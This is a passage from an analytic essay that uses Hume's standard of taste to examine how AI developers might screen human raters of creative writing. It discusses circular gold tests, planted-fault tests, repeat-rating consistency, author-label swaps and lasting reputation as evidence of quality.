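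Majority gold has a further problem, which Christopher MacLachlan finds in Hume's essay. In the wine story, the key vindicates two men against the majority who had laughed at them. MacLachlan argues in Babich's collection that Hume, when he turns to art, replaces the key with "avowed" rules of composition, which a critic uses to silence someone whose response is unusual. Majority gold works like these rules, because it supports the majority against a rater whose judgment is unusual.

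In each row of the table, the chain of justification ends in a decision, and in many real cases the developer gives no argument for that decision. The InstructGPT researchers chose their own preferences, xAI chose which credentials would count, and Forum AI chose which practitioners to interview. The fault in such screening is usually that the developer hasn't supported the gold judgments. It usually isn't circular, because the developer doesn't rely on the raters to support those judgments.

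### Unrecognized judges and self-made canons

Several philosophers have defended Hume in ways a developer might borrow. Jeffrey Wieand, whose argument Windsor discusses, points out that the circle concerns only what people can know. True judges might exist, and their verdicts might settle which works are beautiful, even if nobody could identify the judges. Windsor replies that such a standard would be useless, as Wieand admits, and would leave no reason to believe a standard exists.

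The first part of that reply is decisive for a developer, because a company that has to hire forty people gains nothing from knowing that some applicants may be true judges. But Wieand's point limits what critics of screening can claim. A badly justified test may still have picked excellent raters by luck, so showing that a screen is circular doesn't show that its raters have poor taste.

In *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, Shelley (1994) reads Hume's true judges as ideal critics who are never wrong. Even Sancho's kinsmen fall short, because Hume defines delicacy as letting nothing escape, and each kinsman missed what the other tasted. On this reading, no applicant is a true judge, and a screen can at best find people who come closer than others.

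James Noxon defended the circle as accurate history. In his account, works survive because the people who care most about art admire and protect them, and those people earn their standing by appreciating such works. Windsor accepts this history but replies that it doesn't justify anything. Hume wanted to show that some tastes are better than others, and works and connoisseurs could come to support each other in the same way even if the connoisseurs had bad taste.

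Noxon's description suits a company whose best-scoring raters go on to write the next gold test, and it explains why the company's staff share a taste. Windsor's answer applies with more force to such a company than to Hume. Hume can say that a masterpiece needs the lasting approval of the public, among whom a connoisseur's opinion counts no more than anyone else's. A rater pool has no such public, so only the opinions of the people who write the gold judgments count.

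Galgut (2012), in *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, compares Hume's critics to judges in certain common-law traditions. This suggests a reply to the regress of judges, since courts follow earlier rulings without needing to justify the first one. But a judge's authority comes from her appointment, not from having agreed with earlier judges. She also gives reasons, and a higher court can overturn her. A gold test that only counts matches requires similar deference to earlier judgments, but it doesn't require reasons or allow appeals.

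### Thermometers without a standard

A developer might answer that every measurement has to start somewhere. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometer makers marked their instruments "by Standards kept by each particular Workman", without reference to one another. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher of science Hasok Chang's book of that name, quotes the complaint at the start. Developers who each write their own gold judgments are in much the same position as those thermometer makers.

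The remedy for thermometers was to find fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as water boiling. But to confirm that water always boiled at the same temperature, an experimenter needed a thermometer he could already trust. Thermometers that agreed at the fixed points also disagreed at temperatures in between. The NYU notes describe three that all read 0 at one fixed point and 100 at the other, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. To discover which liquid expands evenly with temperature, the experimenter would have had to know the temperature first. Raters similarly agree that Milton is better than Ogilby but disagree about the two competent stories that a developer needs them to compare.

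Scientists nevertheless made good thermometers, using a method Chang calls epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast, which interviewed him, explains it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct that position. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* gives the example of Victor Regnault, a nineteenth-century French physicist. He required thermometers of the same type to give compatible readings of the same situation, even if the individual instruments differed, and favored the type that behaved most consistently. This was not a final proof, because he could always have varied something else, so he had to judge when the readings agreed well enough to support further work.

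A developer could similarly write provisional gold judgments, invite careful raters to dispute them, correct them where the raters' reasons are good, and test again. The supervisors in *Eye of Judgement* who read candidates' comments already had the material for this. This sensible procedure answers the objection that starting from judgments nobody has argued for must make everything based on them unsound.

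The comparison with thermometers weakens because corrections to a thermometer respond to an independent check. A badly designed thermometer gives inconsistent readings in the same water, whatever its maker believes. Raters can converge without any such check. Suppose two developers each have a large pool of careful raters, and school A makes up 55% of one pool and 45% of the other. Each developer uses its own pool's majority vote as gold, gives everyone the twenty-pair test from the two-school model, keeps those who pass, and repeats the process with new pairs. After three rounds, A raters make up about 98% of the first pool and 2% of the second. In both pools, the rate at which two raters agree rises from about 72% to 81%. Each developer sees steady improvement, but the two pools now give opposite answers on almost every disputed pair.

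Taste therefore needs some regularity that exists whether or not anyone screens for it. Hume thought human nature supplied one. There is some evidence of regularity in how people judge AI-written fiction. For *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three annotators compared 500 pairs of stories, and any two annotators agreed on the better story 76.8% to 84.8% of the time. The researchers shuffled the order and found no significant preference for longer stories, so position and length probably don't explain the agreement. But in each pair, a specially trained model had written one story and a small baseline model the other. If the training worked well, many of these pairs were closer to Hume's example of an obvious mismatch, Milton and Ogilby, than to near equals.

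*The Human Creativity Benchmark* finds that evaluators tend to agree on more checkable measures, such as readability, and to differ by taste on others. It warns that a single average score hides this difference. Developers can probably calibrate raters on readability much as Regnault compared thermometers, but for tone it isn't clear that there is a single quantity to measure.

A rater's answers can also depend on how the developer words the question. Karim asked some participants to pick a model for beauty and others to pick one for personal use. Those choosing for beauty favored shorter, more direct texts, while those choosing for themselves gave more weight to originality and prose quality. The two groups answered different questions, so their choices don't conflict. But some of the agreement in a rater pool may come from shared instructions, and that part would change if the developer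 rewrote them.

### Only a house style

One of several attitudes to the disagreeing thermometers in the NYU notes is that any instrument will do as the standard once people have chosen it. A developer can take the same attitude to taste. It wants a model that writes in the company's style, so it chooses raters who can recognize that style, just as a magazine trains its copy editors. The selection isn't circular, because the developer makes no claim about what is good in general.

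This is the best reply available to most developers, and it describes many gold tests accurately. But a developer who gives this reply can't also claim that the raters are true judges. Their preferences then can't show that the developer's model writes better than a rival's, only that it comes closer to the style the developer asked for.

Few developers keep to such a modest claim. *Rewarding Creativity* uses expert screenwriters to ensure "professional standards". Developers also revise their own guidelines. Staff might change their rubric, for example, because they notice it has been rewarding clichés. If the house style were the only standard, the old rubric couldn't have been mistaken, and the change would be a matter of fashion. Staff who think they corrected an error believe in some standard beyond the rubric, and they need to explain how they recognized that standard.

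### What makes the qualities good ones

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on Hume's aesthetics notes that earlier commentators tended to see a circle in Hume's essay, while more recent ones follow Kivy in seeing a regress. Kivy's regress concerns value judgments, and it would arise even if there had only ever been one panel. In his example, Smith likes a poem and Jones doesn't. Smith cites a critic who praised it, and Jones answers that the critic lacks good sense. Hume would call the critic's good sense a question of fact, but to say that someone has good sense is to approve of her as well as to describe her, so Smith and Jones have only moved their disagreement from the poem to the critic.

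The same thing could happen between two managers at an AI company. One defends a story because a rater with a high test score preferred it. The other replies that timid readers do well on the test. They can agree on the rater's score but still can't settle whether a high score makes someone a better judge of stories.

Windsor thinks Kivy's regress fails because good sense and freedom from prejudice can be measured against matters of fact. For example, whether a critic followed an argument doesn't depend on anyone's feelings about her. He takes more seriously a worry he credits to the philosopher Nick Zangwill: even if an observer can identify all five qualities, what makes them good qualities for a judge of art to have?

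In a guest post on the blog Aesthetics for Birds, Thomas Leddy quotes Zangwill asking what a better sensibility could consist in, if not a tendency to produce better judgments. In a comment below the post, Zangwill says that heavy metal has a huge number of sub-genres he can't tell apart. Being able to distinguish them might make someone a better judge of the music, but he thinks it is nowhere near enough. Similarly, a rater of page layouts might name every typeface at a glance and still choose the uglier page. To show that her skill matters, the developer would have to show that people who have it choose better pages, and to do that, the developer needs to know which pages are better.

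Shelley reconstructs Hume's answer as the claim that everyone values these qualities in a critic. People may dispute whether a particular person is free from prejudice, but not whether freedom from prejudice is good. Windsor doubts that everyone agrees. Some dance music may be best appreciated by people too intoxicated to have much good sense, and the critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without studying them first. Windsor also cites an argument that a judge sometimes needs courage, which isn't on Hume's list, to champion a work against prevailing prejudice. Screening raters by their agreement with gold judgments would tend to remove judges who champion such works.

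Leddy responds to Zangwill's question by asking how anyone could guarantee that a work is good independently of good judges. If nobody can, then it is too much to ask for proof that a judge's qualities lead to correct verdicts, and people have to rely on the qualities they have found worth trusting. A developer could accept this, but it would then need evidence beyond agreement with its own gold judgments that its raters have those qualities.

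### Two ways out

Windsor names two ways Hume could escape the circle. Either an observer can recognize delicacy without relying on taste, or she can recognize good works without relying on people with delicate taste.

A developer could take the first way by testing whether raters notice features that someone else can confirm are there, as the key confirmed the iron and leather. Windsor doubts that this is enough, because a reader may notice a fine stroke when someone points it out and still not feel that it is fine. Leddy disagrees, drawing on a later article by Shelley, and argues that the people who laughed at the kinsmen would also have disliked iron in their wine if they had tasted it. On this account, a failure of taste is a failure to notice what is there, and the right feeling follows once a person perceives it. If so, a developer could learn nearly everything it needs to know from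 a test of perception. The question is partly empirical, and the experiment with clichés proposed earlier would provide some evidence.

The other way requires works whose merit can be established without relying on the raters or on anyone who qualified them. Windsor defends Hume this way, using works that have pleased many generations. Shelley's reading of Hume makes it less certain that such works are independent of the judges. He cites Hume's remark that each person who comes to admire a real poet "is the cause of some new conversion", and takes it to mean that true judges start the process that establishes a work. Windsor replies that it doesn't matter who first drew attention to a work, so long as the public went on to approve of it. A developer who builds a test from famous stories therefore has to ask whether later readers came to enjoy them or only learned that they were supposed to.

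## Tests of a rater that need no verdict on the works

A developer can learn a lot about a candidate without first deciding which of two stories is better. It can damage a story and see whether she notices, show her the same story twice, change the name on it, or ask for reasons that someone else can check. Each test gives a non-circular anchor, which is evidence of a rater's competence that doesn't rest on the kind of verdict she would be hired to give. These tests are attempts to take one of the two ways out of the circle, recognizing a delicate taste without relying on taste.

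### Planted changes

In Hume's model for such a test, a key on a leather thong found in a cask of wine proved that Sancho Panza's kinsmen had really tasted iron and leather. A developer can create a similar test by deliberately altering a work. The developer might remove one foot from a line of a regular sonnet, move a paragraph of a story from the heroine's point of view to her brother's, swap two scenes so that a character mourns a man who is still alive, or shift one column of a page layout by a few pixels. The candidate has to find the change, and the right answer depends only on what the developer edited.

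The changes should vary in size. Many people can notice a quality that appears, in Hume's words, "singly and in a high degree", so only the faint changes test delicacy. The pass mark should allow for misses. Each of Sancho's kinsmen found one ingredient and missed the other, so both would have failed a test that required a perfect score.

The test needs intact poems too, because a candidate who reports a fault in every poem will catch every planted fault. Suppose there are 20 damaged poems and 20 intact ones. Candidate P flags 18 of the damaged poems and 12 of the intact ones, while candidate Q flags 14 and 2. P catches more faults, but Q is much better at telling damaged poems from intact ones. P flags damaged poems only 30 percentage points more often than intact ones, while Q flags them 60 points more often.

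Zhang and Su (2026), in *DramaGrow*, made 120 alterations of this kind to AI-written Chinese dramas of five short episodes. They checked that each edit was present and that the surrounding text matched the original exactly. Half break the story's logic, as when a character uses a secret that nobody has told her or a later episode contradicts an earlier fact. Each drama came from a written specification of who knows what, so anyone can verify these faults. The other half are meant to weaken the drama, for example by cutting the hook at the end of an episode or giving one character's lines to another.

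Zhang and Su used 35 of the logical faults to test AI judges, with an intact copy of each script as a control. A judge working without a rubric caught 66.7% of the damaged scripts and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the intact ones. With a detailed, structured rubric, it caught 67.6% but wrongly flagged 13.3%. When asked to locate the fault as well, the judge with a plainer rubric flagged 65.7% of the damaged scripts but named the right episode in only 55.2%, so some of its catches were lucky guesses. A developer could give human candidates the same test.

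In *DramaGrow*, five human raters, two with professional experience in drama, compared 96 pairs of scripts. In 30 pairs, one script was a weakened copy of the other, but the raters didn't know which pairs these were. For every pair, they recorded their preference, their confidence, a reason for the choice and evidence from the script. All five passed a 75% threshold for attention to the alterations, but the paper doesn't explain how it measured attention. If it counted how often a rater preferred the original, passing required at least 23 of the 30, which someone guessing would reach about once in 380 attempts.

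A majority of the panel also had to confirm that each edit had made the script worse, and only 27 of the 30 weakened scripts passed this check. The edits were known to be there, but the panel judged whether they made the scripts worse, so these pairs partly test whether a candidate shares the panel's taste. If a developer had scored candidates on all 30 pairs and always counted the original as right, a candidate could have lost marks on the other three for agreeing with the panel.

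Windsor finds this limit in the wine story. The key proves that there was leather in the wine, but nothing in the story shows that leather spoils wine. His own example is Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, in which one disciple's receding hand is much too large. Windsor counts this as a blemish in an Italian baroque painting, though it might not be one in a cubist painting. A critic needs a rule about proportion to call it a fault, and Hume draws such rules from works that have lasted. Similarly, a sudden change in point of view may be a mistake in one novel but central to how another is written.

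A good proofreader with dull taste would therefore pass. She would notice every missing metrical foot but might still prefer a regular, lifeless sonnet to a rough one with substance.

Some qualities are also hard to plant. Windsor points out that many of the "ingredients" Hume has in mind exist only in the imagination of the person who perceives them, as when a musician hears an octave and not just two notes. An editor can confirm that she has deleted a comma, but she needs some judgment of her own to know whether her rewrite has removed a sentence's irony. The easiest planted changes to verify are therefore likely to be mechanical, and a test made of them will favor candidates good at spotting mechanical faults.

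### Asking the same question twice

If a candidate gives a story 3 out of 10 on Monday and 8 on Thursday, at least one of the ratings poorly reflects what she thinks of it. A developer can discover this without judging the story.

Even recognized experts can score the same work inconsistently. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Panels of four experts each received a flight of 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges scored the matching samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes scored them anywhere from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

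The chief judge of the competition, held at the California State Fair, told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that the fair was using the data "to weed out" judges who were inconsistent year after year. The fair also planned to cut the number of wines sampled in a day, which could reach 150 or more, to as few as 75, because tired judges may rate erratically. A developer whose raters are inconsistent should likewise check how many stories they read in a day before concluding that they lack taste.

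Preference data for AI models contains similar inconsistencies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, in which the same person had given different scores to the same reply to the same prompt. The paper concluded that in 14 of these cases, people had constructed their preference on the spot. Their two scores differed by an average of 33 points on a 100-point scale. The 44 cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

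Consistency alone is easy to fake, since a rater who gives every story a 7 never contradicts herself. *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) argues that an expert must also respond differently to different things, and combines the two requirements in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS:

CWS = variance between items / variance across repeats of the same item

If there are k stories and the candidate rates each one n times, the top of the fraction is

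n × Σ(mᵢ − m)² / (k − 1)

where mᵢ is her average rating of story i and m is her average over all the stories. For the bottom, the developer squares the distance of each rating from that story's average, adds up the squares, and divides by k(n − 1). The table shows four invented raters who each rated three stories twice.

| Rater | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Between stories | Across repeats | CWS |
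|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Fence-sitter | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 7, 6 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Erratic reader | 2, 8 | 9, 3 | 5, 7 | 0.67 | 12.7 | 0.05 |
| Word counter | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 8 | 12.7 | 0 | Infinite |

The fence-sitter is as consistent as the careful reader but barely distinguishes the stories. The erratic reader uses nearly the whole scale, but her ratings say almost nothing about which story she prefers. (A rating that ignored the stories altogether would give a CWS of around 1 on average in a long test.)

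The word counter gives higher ratings to longer stories without reading them. The stories are 900, 1,400 and 2,000 words long. She never contradicts herself and uses a wide range of ratings, so she gets a perfect score, well ahead of the careful reader. The index measures how consistently a rater responds to differences between works, regardless of which differences they are.

A developer can check whether word count alone predicts a candidate's choices, but this only catches a bias the developer already suspects, so a rater who chose by the number of adjectives could pass. A correlation with length also doesn't prove bad judgment, since the longer stories in a set may be better. To test for a length bias more directly, the developer could repeat one paragraph of a story word for word and see whether the candidate prefers the longer version.

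Evidence that the index identifies experts is mixed. *Empirical assessment of expertise* reports two studies in which the index distinguished experts from nonexperts. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the danger in various weather scenarios. The three groups' index scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience made no difference. Geography students may know a fair amount about weather, but an index of expertise in flying should still separate them from pilots.

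When raters compare pairs of works, the developer can show each pair again later with the order reversed. In the two-school model used earlier, a rater with reliability r gives the same answer both times with probability

r² + (1 − r)²

The formula doesn't include her school. The table compares two tests. One is a twenty-pair gold test written by school A, with a pass mark of 15. The other is a repeat test, in which the candidate sees twenty pairs twice and must give the same answer both times on at least 14 of them.

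| Candidate | Passes school A's gold test | Repeats her own answer | Passes the repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful A (r = 0.9) | 99% | 82% | 95% |
| Careful B (r = 0.9) | 28% | 82% | 95% |
| Careless A (r = 0.76) | 66% | 64% | 36% |
| Very careless A (r = 0.66) | 28% | 55% | 13% |
| Random clicker | 2% | 50% | 6% |
| Always picks the longer text | Depends on the pairs | 100% | 100% |

The repeat test easily separates the careful B rater from the very careless A rater, who have the same chance of passing the gold test. It is slightly worse at excluding random clickers, and it takes 40 judgments instead of 20. These figures depend on the candidate having forgotten her earlier answers and slipping independently each time.

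*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used hidden repeats to check annotators who rated pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Annotators saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, and every repeat rating was within one point of the original. The result is reassuring, but the test is lenient, since anyone who answered only 3 or 4 would have passed. The study also included pairs of identical responses to see whether annotators recognized them.

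Repeat tests could also penalize good judges. Hume remarked that florid writing soon palls, so a good judge might lower her rating when she rereads a florid story. A developer can distinguish this from carelessness by looking at the direction of the changes. Careless ratings should rise and fall about equally, but if many raters independently mark the same story down on a second reading, they have probably noticed something about it.

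### Changing the name on the work

Hume's critic must be able to forget that the author is a friend. To test this, a developer can show the same text to some raters under one author's name and to others under another, and measure how much the ratings differ. Since the text is the same, the developer doesn't need to know how good it is.

In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared pairs of texts, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and the other by GPT-4, and chose the one more faithful to a given literary style. When the labels were correct, they chose the AI text 47.8% of the time. When the labels were swapped, they chose it 61.5% of the time, an increase of 13.7 percentage points. These labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so Queneau's reputation could have explained the shift. But the shift was similar in size when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and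 again when they described the AI as "award-winning".

Authorship has no obvious bearing on whether a text matches a style, so the shift looks like prejudice. In other tasks, a label can rightly affect a rating. Hume wanted a critic to consider the audience for whom a speech was written, and a reader who learns that an awkward poem is a parody should probably reconsider their rating. A developer should therefore swap only details that ought not to affect the answer to its question.

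Not every study finds such a shift. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated short stories that the researchers had labeled as human work, labeled as AI work, or left unlabeled. The average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37, and the differences were not statistically significant. With about 250 readers across the three conditions, the gap of 0.20 between the human and AI labels has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way. These results don't rule out a modest penalty for the AI label, but they suggest it is smaller than the 0.81 points in *Beauty Is Human*, if the rating scales are comparable. *Beauty Is Human* named particular poets, and a poet's name may impress readers more than the word "human". Labels may also matter more when readers choose between two texts, because a label can settle a close choice.

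These results describe groups, and screening individuals would require a much longer test. To detect a shift of 13.7 points in one rater's choices at two standard errors, a developer would need a little over 100 pairs with correct labels and as many with swapped ones, ten times the length of the twenty-pair tests considered so far. A shorter test could detect only extreme prejudice. Label swaps are more useful for checking whether the whole pool is biased, and if it is, the developer can often hide the names.

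A rater who clicks at random passes easily because names don't affect her choices, and so does one who counts words. A rater who realizes what the test is for can pass by ignoring the labels while she takes it. The test also detects only prejudice about what is on the label, so it can miss a reader who is fair to AI writing but dislikes every story in a dialect that isn't her own.

### Reasons that others can check

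Raters' reasons give a developer more to examine than their choices alone. *DramaGrow* required raters to give one main reason for each preference and quote one line as evidence. Suppose a rater prefers script A because in script B the maid mentions the will before anyone has told her about it, and the rater quotes the maid's line. Anyone can find the line and search the earlier scenes, even if they have no taste in drama. This check doesn't depend on which script is better, because it establishes only whether the slip is there. Deciding whether the slip outweighs everything else in B still requires judgment.

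It also does not establish that the slip decided her choice. She may have liked A from the opening scene and looked for a reason afterwards. A developer could test this by correcting the maid's line and showing her the pair again. If she now prefers B, the slip mattered to her. If she still rejects B and gives a new reason, her original explanation was probably an afterthought.

People who assess a rater's reasons may also reward length. Zhang and Su showed five outside reviewers AI judges' explanations for 32 pairs on which the human panel had been divided. A majority of the reviewers found 30 of the 32 explanations reasonable when the judges had used a structured rubric, but only 17 when they had used none. The outputs with the rubric were nearly three times as long. Yet on pairs where the human panel had a clear preference, the AI judges matched it 53.8% of the time with the rubric and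 55.3% without. Human candidates can also write long, plausible explanations, and some will have an AI model write them.

A related worry is that some people judge well but can't explain their judgments. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) estimates how much of people's preferences written criteria can capture. One test used stories that Reddit users had written in response to prompts. One model used program checks and an AI judge's scores to predict which stories would get many upvotes. The scores covered criteria such as whether the rhythm holds when the story is read aloud. A second model had the same scores and also the text of the stories.

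The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a popular story above an unpopular one, where guessing would score 0.5. The model given only the criteria scored 0.665, and the one that also read the stories scored 0.792. The criteria therefore accounted for about 57% of the fuller model's gain over guessing (0.165 of 0.292). Removing misleading cues lowers the fuller model's score toward 0.73, so the real gap between the two models may be smaller.

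There was no gap for best-of lists chosen by experts. Across the fields in the study, experts' selections were the easiest preferences to capture in written criteria, and community votes were the hardest. A test that requires good reasons could therefore favor raters who share the experts' taste over raters who share the community's, even if both judge equally carefully.

The two models' disagreements suggest what such a test might miss. Given 22 stories about a necromancer, the model with only the criteria chose a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it had top marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The fuller model chose a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Across more than 7,000 AI-written stories, the fuller model gave more weight than the other to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Nobody asked readers which necromancer story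 was better. But on real Reddit stories, when the two models picked different favorites, the fuller model's choice was the readers' favorite 1.5 times as often as the other model's.

This is indirect evidence about raters, because Spangher and colleagues studied models and existing votes, not people explaining their own choices. They also don't claim that the gap consists of tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. Their annotators could often name what distinguished the stories that the criteria undervalued, such as novelty or a twist, but found it hard to describe further. A candidate may likewise know exactly where a story becomes engaging without being able to say why.

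A developer can partly allow for this by having candidates mark the sentence where a story goes wrong and explain the fault in a few words, then grading the answers on accuracy and not style. A candidate who can find the fault but not explain it would then have a fair chance, though a rater who responds to the rhythm of a whole story may have no single sentence to mark.

### What a pass establishes

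The four tests cover parts of three of Hume's marks. Planted changes test whether a candidate notices things, which is part of delicacy. Label swaps test freedom from whatever prejudice the labels might trigger. Good sense shows in a candidate's reasons and in whether she notices that a character knows too much. None of the tests measures practice or comparison directly. Practiced raters may well repeat their ratings more reliably, but so would the word counter. A developer who wants to know what a candidate has read would do better to ask her.

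A person could pass all four tests and still be a poor judge. A pedant might notice every missing metrical foot, give the same verdict each time, ignore names and quote the right line in support of every complaint, yet believe that the best poem is the one with the fewest faults. The tests would not reveal this mistake, because none of them examines her view of what makes a poem good.

Passing these tests is therefore not enough to show that a rater is a true judge, and sometimes it isn't necessary either. A true judge might change her mind on a second reading or be unable to explain a sound choice, and a fine judge of free verse may never have learned to scan a sonnet. A developer should use tests that suit the work and treat a single failure as a reason to look more closely. Careful readers from schools A and B would usually pass the same tests but still give opposite verdicts on the goldfish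 poems.

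## Tests that use lasting reputation and other audiences

Planted changes can show whether a rater notices an oversized hand in a painting, but not whether the hand is a fault. Works that people have enjoyed for centuries might provide a reason to call it a fault that doesn't depend on the raters or on whoever wrote the gold judgments. The recorded choices of audiences outside the project provide a different kind of check.

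### Works that outlast fashion

Hume thought that authority or prejudice could give a bad poet a "temporary vogue", but that "his reputation will never be durable or general". Later readers and foreigners don't share the loyalties that helped him, so they see his faults. Philosophers call this the test of time, though Hume doesn't use the phrase.

Windsor argues that the test breaks the circle Kivy described, because the approval of a wide public picks out good works before anyone has identified a true judge. People can then observe what pleases in those works and state it as rules of art. The rules show which critics have a delicate taste, and the joint verdict of those critics settles the merit of other works. Windsor insists on this order because if true judges had written the rules, nobody could use the rules to identify them.

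Hume's essay gives few examples of such rules, but Windsor finds one in another of Hume's books. The rule is that painters and sculptors should balance their figures, because an unbalanced figure suggests falling and injury. The rules are open to revision. Critics faulted the Italian poet Ariosto for incoherent stories and for mixing comic and serious styles. Hume believed readers enjoyed Ariosto's inventiveness despite these traits, but added that if the traits themselves gave pleasure, they could not be faults.

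Windsor argues that asking whether a candidate likes the lasting works would show very little, since nearly everyone likes them. In Hume's story, everyone who drank from the cask thought the wine was good, and Sancho's kinsmen stood out by finding what kept it from being better.

### Turning old works into a screening test

A developer could build a qualification test on Windsor's account as follows:

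1. Collect stories that readers in several countries and periods have continued to enjoy, along with forgotten stories of the same kind and date.
2. Find a quality that is more common in the lasting stories and state it as a rule. Suppose, for example, that their surprise endings usually depend on a detail the reader has already seen.
3. Show the candidate an obvious case, such as two versions of a simple story, one with the earlier detail and one in which the ending comes from nowhere. Ask which she prefers.
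4. If she prefers the prepared ending, give her unfamiliar stories in which the preparation is subtle, and others in which one necessary detail is missing. Ask which endings work and why, without mentioning the rule.
5. Count how often she finds the missing preparation, and how often she complains of it where nothing is missing.
6. Repeat the process with other rules.

The first step includes forgotten stories to avoid mistaking a common feature for one that helps stories last. For example, if most lasting Victorian novels contain an inheritance, but most forgotten ones do too, inheritances probably didn't help the novels last.

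The third step makes the test fair. In Hume's essay, a good critic silences a bad one by showing that a principle the bad critic already accepts from her own taste applies to the work they disagree about. A candidate who prefers the unprepared ending even in the obvious case may belong to another school of taste, so the developer should leave that rule out of her score. If she accepts the rule in the obvious case but misses it in the subtle ones, she has failed by her own standard.

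Even so, Windsor thinks Hume goes too far in saying that the bad critic "must" conclude that the fault is hers, because a rule gives only a reason that other considerations may outweigh. The evidence for someone's delicacy grows as she applies more rules successfully. Rules also apply to a work's parts one at a time. Noticing the oversized hand in the Caravaggio does little to show how good the whole painting is, so a candidate could pass the test and still weigh beauties against faults badly.

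Lasting reputation is also hard to use as a test for new forms such as phone apps, since nobody knows which apps people will admire in 200 years. A developer could borrow the rule about balance from painting, but would need evidence that it holds for phone screens.

### Who keeps a work alive

The test assumes that works last because people enjoy them, but people can only enjoy what publishers print, schools assign and museums hang. The French painter Gustave Caillebotte, who had inherited a fortune, bought his friends' pictures when few others wanted them, and in 1894 he left the collection to the state. After years of negotiation, officials accepted 38 works and rejected the rest, according to Cutting (2003), a psychologist's study of how Impressionist paintings become and remain popular. Apart from a few drawings, Caillebotte had collected only the seven artists now called the "major"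 Impressionists, including Monet, Renoir and Degas.

Cutting counted how often each picture appeared in books at Cornell University. Pictures from the collection that now hang in the Musée d'Orsay in Paris appeared about 50 times each on average, and the others about ten times. The officials may have chosen the better pictures, but their choice also determined which ones the public would see.

Caillebotte's own reputation took longer to establish. The director of the National Gallery of Art in Washington said he "was left out of the early histories of Impressionism", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gustave Caillebotte’s role in Impressionist history illuminated in ‘Painter’s Eye’* (2015). Ten years later, The Brooklyn Rail's *Gustave Caillebotte* (2025) called him indispensable to early French modernism. He had not needed to sell his pictures, and this may have kept them out of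 public view.

Caravaggio's reputation declined in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered only in the early twentieth. Windsor notes that historians often blame the decline on attacks by a rival, Giovanni Baglione, so it could reflect the kind of prejudice that Hume expected time to remove. But the recovery took more than two centuries, and a test built from lasting works in 1850 would probably have left Caravaggio out. Hume's theory can allow for a long delay, but a developer who has to choose works now may leave out artists whose reputations have not yet recovered.

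A reputation can also last by chance. Suppose two equally good poems have each appeared in one anthology. Each new editor opens an earlier anthology at random and reprints whichever of the two poems it contains. Over many editions, each poem's share of the reprints settles near a fixed value, but that value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Half the time, one poem ends up with more than three times as many reprints as the other. A later observer would then see lasting approval for one poem and not the other, even though they are equally good.

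Hume's appeal to foreigners helps with this problem. If editors in five countries went through the process separately, all five countries would favor the same poem only one time in 16. Agreement among separate publics is therefore much better evidence than a long reputation in one country. But translators often start with works that are already famous at home, and then the publics aren't separate.

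In *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (2003), the economist Victor Ginsburgh compared prizes for films and books with signs of how well the works had lasted, such as critics' later lists of the best films, and concluded that prizes were poor predictors of lasting reputation. He also considered a piano competition in which the order of performance, drawn by lot, affected the rankings. A high ranking helped a pianist's career, so a lucky draw could lead to lasting success. These findings weaken the case for requiring raters to have won prizes, but they also show that reputation can grow from causes unrelated to skill.

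### Whether familiarity explains survival

Cutting suspected that famous paintings stay famous partly because people come to like what they have seen before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. He took 66 pictures that Caillebotte had owned or painted and matched each with another by the same artist, in a similar style and on a similar subject. Over 20 months, he and an assistant found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books. He used the number of reproductions of each picture to estimate how likely people were to have seen it.

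When 166 students chose the picture they liked better from each pair, they chose the more often reproduced one 59% of the time. They preferred the pictures Caillebotte chose no more often than the matched pictures, so by this measure he had no special skill at choosing, at least among works by the same seven painters. The students said they recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures, and their preferences were not reliably related to recognition.

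This last result matters for any test that uses old works. If Cutting is right, a candidate may prefer a poem because she saw it years ago, even if she has forgotten it, so discarding the answers of candidates who say they know a text would not fully remove the effect. Using less famous works by lasting authors would reduce the problem, provided that readers in several countries have enjoyed those works too.

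Cutting then tested children aged six to nine, who had seen much less art. He reports 63 children, although his figures for each age add up to 70. They chose the more often reproduced picture 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. The age groups tended to like the same pictures, apparently those with brighter colors, so the children weren't answering at random. Cutting took the result as evidence that exposure, not quality, explains the adults' choices. Hume could explain it differently, since children also lack practice and comparison.

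The final experiment gives stronger evidence because Cutting controlled the exposure himself. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed students pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. The pictures came from 51 pairs, and students saw the less often reproduced picture in each pair four times and the other once. Later, 116 students chose between the pictures in each pair. They picked the more often reproduced one 48% of the time, compared with 57% for students in the first study, who had not seen the pictures in class.

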